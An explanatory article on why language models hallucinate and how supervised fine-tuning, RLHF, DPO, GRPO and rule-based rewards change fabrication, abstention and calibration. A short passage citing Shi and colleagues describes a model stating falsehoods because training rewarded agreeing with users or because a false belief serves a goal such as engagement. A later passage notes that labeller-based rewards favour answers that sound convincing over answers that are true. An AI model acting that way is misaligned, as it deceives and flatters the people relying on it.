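# Training language models not to hallucinate: human feedback, written principles and rule-based rewards

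## What counts as a hallucination, and how does training with a reward work?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or isn't supported by the source it was given. One common remedy is to train the model further with a *reward*, a number that is higher for better answers. Depending on what the reward measures, the model ends up getting more facts right, admitting doubt more often or merely sounding more certain.

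Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence (*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the article did not support. Once models began to answer questions from memory, the word came to cover any fluent factual error. OpenAI kept the word in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) but acknowledged that it can make a model sound human.

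### Checking against a text, checking against the world

A *closed-domain* hallucination adds to or contradicts a text supplied in the prompt. In an example invented by Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. A model's summary gets the revenue right but claims that TechCorp beat expectations and that the chief executive praised its performance. A reader can catch both errors by comparing the summary with the article. OpenAI's definition also covers made-up information that isn't in the article.

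An *open-domain* hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model makes when it hasn't been given a text to work from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but recognizing this requires knowledge from outside the conversation.

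A sentence can be a hallucination by one standard and not by the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but is still a closed-domain hallucination because it contradicts the text. Liu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would probably mark this reply wrong, and a researcher on general question answering probably would not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test name its reference (the article, an encyclopedia, a database) and state which source takes precedence when two conflict. A claim that the reference cannot settle then counts as unknown.

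Some researchers want separate words for the two standards. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction from Augenstein and colleagues, for whom *factuality* requires a check against the world, while *hallucination* concerns only whether an answer matches the evidence the model should have used. The broader usage, in which "hallucination" covers both, is more common, so a claim that a method "reduces hallucination" means little unless the reader knows what the answers were checked against. A reward that compares answers with a supplied article trains a different skill from one that compares them with the world.

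"The bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge possibly opened in 1931" are different claims, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as the same when a grader extracts claims from an answer. Words such as "possibly" and "I think" are called *hedges*. "I am 70% sure it was 1931" is more useful to a grader than either version, because the grader can collect many such answers and check whether about 70% are right.

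### Mistakes, lies and "I don't know"

A language model can make a false statement without lying. For example, a model might wrongly tell a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this statement could have at least three causes. The model may lack the information and produce a plausible completion. It may have learned the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing a goal that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues classify ordinary hallucination as "behavioral deception", a label that covers any output that systematically misleads people, without implying intent.

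*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying more narrowly. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. A model that consistently holds the same wrong belief about the date of a battle, and gives that date, is inaccurate but honest.

People disagree about whether a program has beliefs at all, so Ren and colleagues use a working substitute, B, which is the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. If its answers vary, they record "no belief" and do not count the statement as a lie. Many open-domain hallucinations probably belong in this category. For example, a chatbot that invented a new expansion of "PGGB" at each attempt would be stating falsehoods without contradicting any steady belief.

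Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran into the same difficulty when they trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They saw no way to tell what the model believed, so they measured truthfulness instead of honesty. Rewards for factual accuracy share this limit, because a reward based only on whether the answer matches the facts penalizes a lie and an innocent mistake equally.

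An *abstention* is a response that declines to answer on the grounds that the model is unsure, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. It asserts nothing about the subject of the question, so it cannot be a hallucination about that subject. It can still be dishonest if it falsely signals uncertainty about a question the model answers reliably elsewhere. An abstention differs from a refusal made to avoid harm, where the model may be able to answer correctly.

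### Pretraining, imitation, reward

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer feeds the model a vast body of text and adjusts its internal parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next word. The pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. It also tends to invent plausible details, for statistical reasons that hold even when the training text contains no errors.

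The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). People write example answers to prompts, and training makes those answers more probable by minimising −log p(answer | prompt), summed over the examples. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

Imitation is limited as a training method because good demonstrations are expensive and many prompts have no single right answer. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a new one. So in the last stage the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from human judgements, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields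 36.

### How a comparison becomes a score

Labellers cannot sit beside the model during training and judge every answer. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r. The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

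The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

Suppose a user asks where a minor poet was born. Answer A names a town and adds a sentence about the poet's childhood there. Answer B states that the birthplace is uncertain. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. If the labeller does pick A, the training loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the next update moves the two scores towards each other. Repeating this over tens of thousands of comparisons fits the scores to the labellers' choices.

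Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The score's calculation doesn't use the poet's actual birthplace. The birthplace affects the score only to the extent that labellers knew it, looked it up, or reacted to something that tends to accompany correct answers.

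### Raising the score without drifting too far

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model (the *policy*, written π) to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy, and π_ref the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The first term is the expected reward. The second charges the policy for drifting: KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, and β sets the price. Say the starting model gave some answer a probability of 1% and the policy now gives it 20%. The log of that ratio is ln 20, about 3.0. At β = 0.1 the charge is 0.3, so a score of 1.5 is worth 1.2 after the deduction.

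Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model learned from. The reward model is accurate only on such answers, and without the penalty the policy would move towards others whose high scores are meaningless. The penalty also preserves some variety, because the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard algorithm for this stage in RLHF is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy.

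*Direct preference optimisation*, DPO, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

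$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Before the first update, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for the pairs that the current policy orders most wrongly. What the model learns therefore depends on which answers went into the pairs and who or what chose the preferred ones.

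*Group relative policy optimisation*, GRPO, keeps the sampling and drops a different component. PPO normally trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can credit an answer for doing better than expected. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The *advantage* of answer i is

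$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer receives it. Take four answers, one right with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the first more likely and the others less so.

If all four answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the mean, so comparing them doesn't change the policy. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. The drift penalty is less standard here than in RLHF. *DeepSeekMath* keeps it as a separate term in the loss, but *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave it out.

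### Where the number comes from

None of this machinery fixes what the reward measures. For that a developer has three main sources.

One is human preference, as in InstructGPT. It works for any kind of prompt, and it rewards whatever persuades the labeller.

The second is a language model that compares or scores answers using principles written by people. Its judgements replace the labellers' choices, which is why this is called *AI feedback*. The best-known version is *Constitutional AI*, in which a model also criticises and revises its own drafts under the same principles. AI feedback costs far less per comparison than human labelling. But a judge working from memory alone has gaps in its knowledge, and a principle such as "prefer the more truthful answer" doesn't fill them.

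The third source of reward is a rule. A program may compare the final answer with a stored correct one, or a model may check a list of explicit conditions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Rules tie the reward to the facts more directly than preferences do, but only when the facts are available, which they aren't for many real questions.

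Developers can choose the source of the feedback and the training algorithm independently. GRPO can use a reward model's scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or a rule, as in *TruthRL*. DPO can use pairs that a labeller ranked or pairs that a program sorted into right and wrong. The term "RLHF" specifies human feedback, but "DPO" names only the algorithm, so a reader who knows that a developer used DPO can't tell from that whether anybody checked the answers.

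### Counting on 100 questions

Take an invented test of 100 factual questions with known answers. With each answer the model also states how confident it is.

| Response | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, 90% confident | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Answer, 60% confident | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | – | – |

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and answers 50 correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines to answer 20. Its *accuracy* is the share of all questions it answers correctly, 50%. Its *hallucination rate* is the share it answers wrongly, 30%, and its *abstention rate* is the share it declines to answer, 20%. The three rates add up to 100%, so if one falls, at least one of the others must rise. Some studies divide wrong answers by the number of attempted questions instead, which gives the same model a hallucination rate of 37.5% (30 of 80). Hallucination rates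 from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same denominator.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to attempt the 20 questions it used to skip, and it gets four of them right. Accuracy rises to 54% and the hallucination rate to 46%. The model would score higher on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In the table, the answers with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time (32 of 40), and the answers with 60% confidence are right 45% of the time (18 of 40). The model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 15 in the second, an average of 12.5 points over its 80 answers.

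The percentages in the table are *verbalised confidence*, which the model writes out as part of its answer. A model also assigns an internal probability to every token it generates, and it may be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on the other. Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its user may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. A model that gave 62.5% confidence for each of these 80 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since 50 of them are right, but the 30 wrong answers would look as reliable as the rest.

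## Why does fine-tuning produce hallucinations at all?

Some hallucinations come from pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained may complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a specific date even if that date never appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model must invent such facts at some minimum rate, even when every sentence it learned from is true.

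### Facts that appear only once

The proof starts from an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues test the classifier on a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. They show that

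$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err is how often the model generates a falsehood and err_class is how often the classifier goes wrong. The factor of 2 is easiest to see with a false statement that the classifier accepts. It makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepted it because the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much.

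The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model generates statements whose probability it puts above the threshold with how often such statements occur in the real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, just rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss.

Correct spelling follows patterns, so the classifier can do well on it and the minimum error is close to zero, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the text's only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the *singleton rate* and show that a calibrated pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

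The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw only once, but their number indicates how many birthdays are missing from the text. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation is something new by the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If 20 in 100 birthday statements are one-offs, about 20 of the next 100 will concern people the model has never read about. For each of them, the model has 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer any.

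A calibrated model can't avoid the problem by always declining to give a date, because it states dates about as often as its training text does, and obituaries state dates. Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't remove the problem either, since the theorem already covers text that contains them.

"At least about 20%" is a rounded version of the result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

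$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million statements and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With a million statements it falls to about 8%, so the result is useful mainly for large bodies of text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in the 100-million case would be at most about 20.1%, so the minimum is close to the best that calibrated training can achieve.

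The simplified setting assumes that the training text contains no errors and that test questions appear in the same proportions as in training. Each question has one right answer and one way to write it, and that answer is random and independent of the answers to other questions. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text and multiple phrasings to make hallucination worse. The independence assumption probably overstates the problem, because many real facts are partly guessable. A person's name often gives a clue to their birthplace.

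Not every hallucination fits this pattern. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which makes sense because texts mention them constantly. But personal pages and other people's reference lists also mention books and articles repeatedly, and models still often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model's design can also make errors unavoidable. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" they had no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two were equally common, the models had to be wrong half the time.

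A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The model answered 16% of the questions correctly, but the correct answer was among its most probable answers for 37% of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tested eight model configurations from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on 2,925 questions. Each question gave a description of a scientist that fitted two candidates, plus a fact that ruled one of them out. The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of the questions, depending on the configuration. In many of those cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

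The minimum error rate applies only while the model stays calibrated. Lecture notes from MIT give an extreme case, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It never hallucinates, but its δ is close to 1, so the inequality holds trivially and the minimum is zero. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model that no longer hallucinates after further training should be poorly calibrated by their measure. The mathematics therefore allows fine-tuning to fix the problem by teaching the model to abstain. In practice, fine-tuning on example answers can make hallucination worse.

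### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 talk called "RL and Truthfulness". According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off that graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns only to look up what it has and state it.

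Now suppose the data include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", but the film is not in the graph. The answer is correct, and the training procedure treats it like the previous one. But this time the model has nothing to look up, so it learns to produce a plausible title anyway. If this argument is right, a developer can teach a model to hallucinate using data that contain no errors.

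The opposite mismatch occurs when the example answer is "I don't know" but the model has the fact. Imitating that answer makes the model less likely to state things it would have got right. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who wrote out Schulman's argument at greater length, describes a common way for both mismatches to occur at once (Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). A developer trains an open model to reproduce a stronger model's answers. Because the two models have different knowledge, the copy learns to state facts it doesn't have and to abstain on questions it could have answered. Schulman made a similar prediction about Alpaca, a recipe in which a smaller model learned from the output of a larger OpenAI model.

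Even a careful writer can't avoid this problem just by checking the answers, because the writer can't tell from a question or an encyclopedia what is stored in the model's parameters. One model may easily answer a question that another can't, so the same example can be good training for the first and bad for the second.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model writes the answers. In the birthday example, a model that has learned the date gives it correctly and is rewarded every time, while a model that guesses is right about once in 365 attempts. A scorer who has the correct date can grade both without knowing what either model has learned, and training then makes the guesses less likely. The reward must rank a wrong answer below an abstention, because under a plain right-or-wrong score even a one-in-365 guess scores higher on average than "I don't know".

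Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. Schulman therefore wanted to use supervised examples to show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Goldberg suggests a reward that is very high for a correct answer, medium to low for an abstention and strongly negative for a wrong answer. He warns that the values are hard to get right, since a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. OpenAI has published the same ranking of these three outcomes, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but without numbers.

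Schulman thought the reward model OpenAI was then using gave only a weak signal for this purpose. It learned from rankings, which record that one answer is better than another but not by how much. A preference for "I don't know" over a dangerous falsehood is recorded in the same way as a preference for a tidy paragraph over a messy one. The gap between two fitted scores can vary, but under the Bradley-Terry formula it reflects how reliably labellers prefer one answer to the other, not how bad an error is. To decide whether to answer at 40% confidence, a model needs to have learned how the harm of being wrong compares with the benefit of being right.

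Labellers also often lack the information to check a claim, so in Schulman's words the reward depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are harder still, because a 100-line program may contain one error, and a single comparison between two programs gives little indication of where it is.

Schulman's argument assumes that fine-tuning changes only how the model reads from its knowledge graph, not the graph itself. A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that developers usually update all of a model's parameters, or use a method that affects many layers. In that case the model might learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining, without learning to guess.

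### Which wrong answer does the model give?

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a question lay outside a fine-tuned model's knowledge, the model's wrong answers tended to resemble the answers attached to the *unfamiliar* examples in its fine-tuning data. Unfamiliar examples are those that involve concepts the pretrained model hadn't learned. The experiments in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* covered supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward-model training, using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

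When a model has no better answer, it seems to fall back on a default, and the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data set that default. If those examples are labelled with specific names and dates, the default is a specific name or date. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar examples with "I don't know" and fine-tuned again. The new model answered "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar.

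This directly supports the behavioural part of Schulman's argument. It also supports his claim that a model has some internal indication of whether it knows the answer to a simple question, because otherwise its abstentions couldn't have tracked familiarity on new questions. But it weakens the case that reinforcement learning is necessary. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to abstain sensibly here, although somebody first had to identify which questions were unfamiliar to that particular model. Kang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as another way to teach this, with a reward that favours uncertain answers over wrong ones.

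### Learning new facts, losing old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that when fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, the model starts making mistakes about some facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment and looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They count as a hallucination any wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, a narrower definition than usual.

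They first tested what the model knew by asking it each question 20 times, each time with three different worked examples in the prompt. If the model was right every time, they labelled the fact "highly known", and if it was never right, they labelled it "unknown". They discarded the rest. This is slow, but it gives the developer the information that Schulman's human writer lacked.

The questions were short and covered relations in Wikipedia, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out a separate set of known facts for testing. They saw the same trends in all three models they used (Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). The figures here are for the smallest model.

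For the first one or two passes through the data, the model mainly learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-back facts rose to 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-back ones fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, so those facts caused the drop rather than fine-tuning itself.

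They also tried updating only part of the network. A language model alternates between *attention* layers, which carry information from one word to another, and *feed-forward* layers, which process each word separately.

| Parameters updated | Training data | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-back known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
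| Feed-forward only | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All | Known only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The objection to Schulman's picture is partly right. Updating all the parameters does add new facts to the model, nearly 95% of them in this case, but it also corrupts facts that nobody was trying to change.

### Bergadena and Milan

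To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. They made some names by combining real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for others. The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. The random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale, so a simple shortage of storage space can't explain the larger drop.

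Intermediate names gave intermediate results. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifier, and measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities before any fine-tuning. With 10,000 new facts, the loss of accuracy followed the similarity:

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost (points) |
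|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that pairs a representation of each subject, k, with a direction for its answer, u. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of any answer y to the question about Milan by roughly

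$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\cdot\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\ k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The first product is large and positive for Greece. The second is the overlap between the two subjects. Bergadena and Milan overlap a lot, so Greece gains ground on Italy as the answer for Milan, and after enough such steps it may overtake. A random identifier pushes just as hard towards Greece but hardly overlaps with Milan at all. This is a simplified model, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts which conditions will cause more forgetting, without predicting how much.

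Kaplan and colleagues take these results as evidence against a purely behavioural explanation like Schulman's. If answering unfamiliar questions merely taught the model to guess, training on names like Loc_fcfb46ee ought to do as much harm as training on names like Bergadena. That's a fair inference about what they measured, the loss of facts the model already had. But Schulman's worry was mostly about questions the model *can't* answer, and the held-back set contains none. A model could still say correctly that Milan is in Italy and yet have learned to name a country for every place it has never heard of. Kang and colleagues tested questions the model couldn't answer and found that the answers in the unfamiliar training examples did shape what it said. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could well cause both the loss of known facts and the habit of guessing.

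### Keeping the old answers in place

If a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, the table of partial updates suggests that training only the attention layers is a simple remedy. If the developer does want new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend *self-distillation*. They fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts so that it learns the format, then freeze a copy. They then continue training on the full mixture, adding a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, much like the one that keeps a policy near its starting model in RLHF.

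With this penalty, accuracy on the held-back facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on changes to the parameters left accuracy between 78% and 84%, against 91% for self-distillation. According to the memory model, this is because the damage comes from movement towards particular wrong answers. A penalty on outputs acts on that movement directly, while a penalty on the overall size of the parameter changes applies equally to harmless movement.

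Real fine-tuning data are rarely lists of facts about places, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, which has factual claims scattered through answers to general instructions. They judged how useful the answers were with AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to compare responses.

| Training method | AlpacaEval preference rate | Change in factual accuracy from peak | Change from before training |
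|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The model scored 38.8% on AlpacaEval before this training, so all three methods made it more useful, though the gain was smaller when only the attention layers were trained. Standard fine-tuning left the model's factual accuracy 2.6 points below its level before training, a smaller loss than the drop from its peak. At least for a model of this size, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data causes some forgetting, but much less than in the experiment where half the training examples were new facts.

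## Does ordinary RLHF make models fabricate less?

The best-known evidence that human feedback reduces hallucination comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with a reward based on general human preference. On closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from. A table in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing the model, shows that after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the model made things up in about 8% of its answers.

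The pipeline as a whole therefore roughly halved the rate, but the reinforcement learning stage seems to have pushed it back up.

### What InstructGPT's labellers were told

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers. While collecting the training data, they told the labellers to rank helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They said these two were what they really cared about, but prioritising them in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

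Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a little-known botanist. One answer fills a paragraph with plausible details, some of them wrong. The other gives two correct facts and adds that little else is known. The training instructions gave a labeller some reason to prefer the first answer, even if the labeller noticed a mistake in it.

The evaluation instructions were stricter. A summary could use only details from the input. If a question rested on a false premise, the answer had to reject the premise, and a vague "It's not totally clear" wasn't enough. But labellers were still told to choose a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine.

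The labellers marked whether each answer to a closed-domain task contained a hallucination. Few customer prompts were for such tasks. Summarisation made up 4.2% and questions about a supplied text 2.6%, compared with 12.4% for open questions and 45.6% for open-ended writing. Because there were so few examples, Ouyang and colleagues pooled the results for models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 21% and 41% figures don't cover facts that a model recalls from memory.

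GPT-3 was also a weak baseline. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, beginning with one to explain the theory of gravity. A model that continues a news article in the same way will add a lot of material that the article doesn't contain. Some of the fall from 41% to 21% probably came from the model learning to do the task at all.

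### Measuring from the supervised model

The supervised model is a better baseline for the effect of reinforcement learning, because it already follows instructions. OpenAI pooled these figures across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

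OpenAI doesn't explain why InstructGPT's hallucination rate is 17% here and 21% in the paper. Both figures are more than twice the supervised model's 8%, and a developer deciding whether to add reinforcement learning to a supervised model would care about that increase, even though a customer choosing between GPT-3 and InstructGPT would see a fall from 41%.

Labellers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model 73% of the time. The two results are compatible because most of the prompts had no source text to contradict. Together they show that a model can do better on overall preference while making up more in its summaries.

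The supervised model's low rate may be partly due to the human-written examples it imitated. It may also have written less, and a short summary has less room for fabricated details. When discussing a different test, on toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the supervised model might be giving very short or degenerate answers. The published rates count faulty answers rather than faulty claims, so we can't tell from them whether the model was careful or just brief.

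Reading-comprehension scores also suggest that reinforcement learning did some harm. SQuADv2 contains questions about short passages, and the model should reply "Not in background" when the passage doesn't answer the question. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64.3 and the supervised model 57.7. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the score fell to 43.7. F1 also penalises correct but wordy answers, so the drop doesn't measure fabrication alone.

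Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by adding a term to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ was 27.8. The score on SQuADv2 rose to 59.9, and the name "InstructGPT" refers to this version. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty alone didn't restore the scores, even with a β of 2.0, 100 times the usual setting. A plausible reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers the model writes to customers' prompts, while the new term trains it on a much wider range of text.

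### More truth on TruthfulQA, and more hedging

The reinforcement learning stage appears to have helped on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Graders judge separately whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

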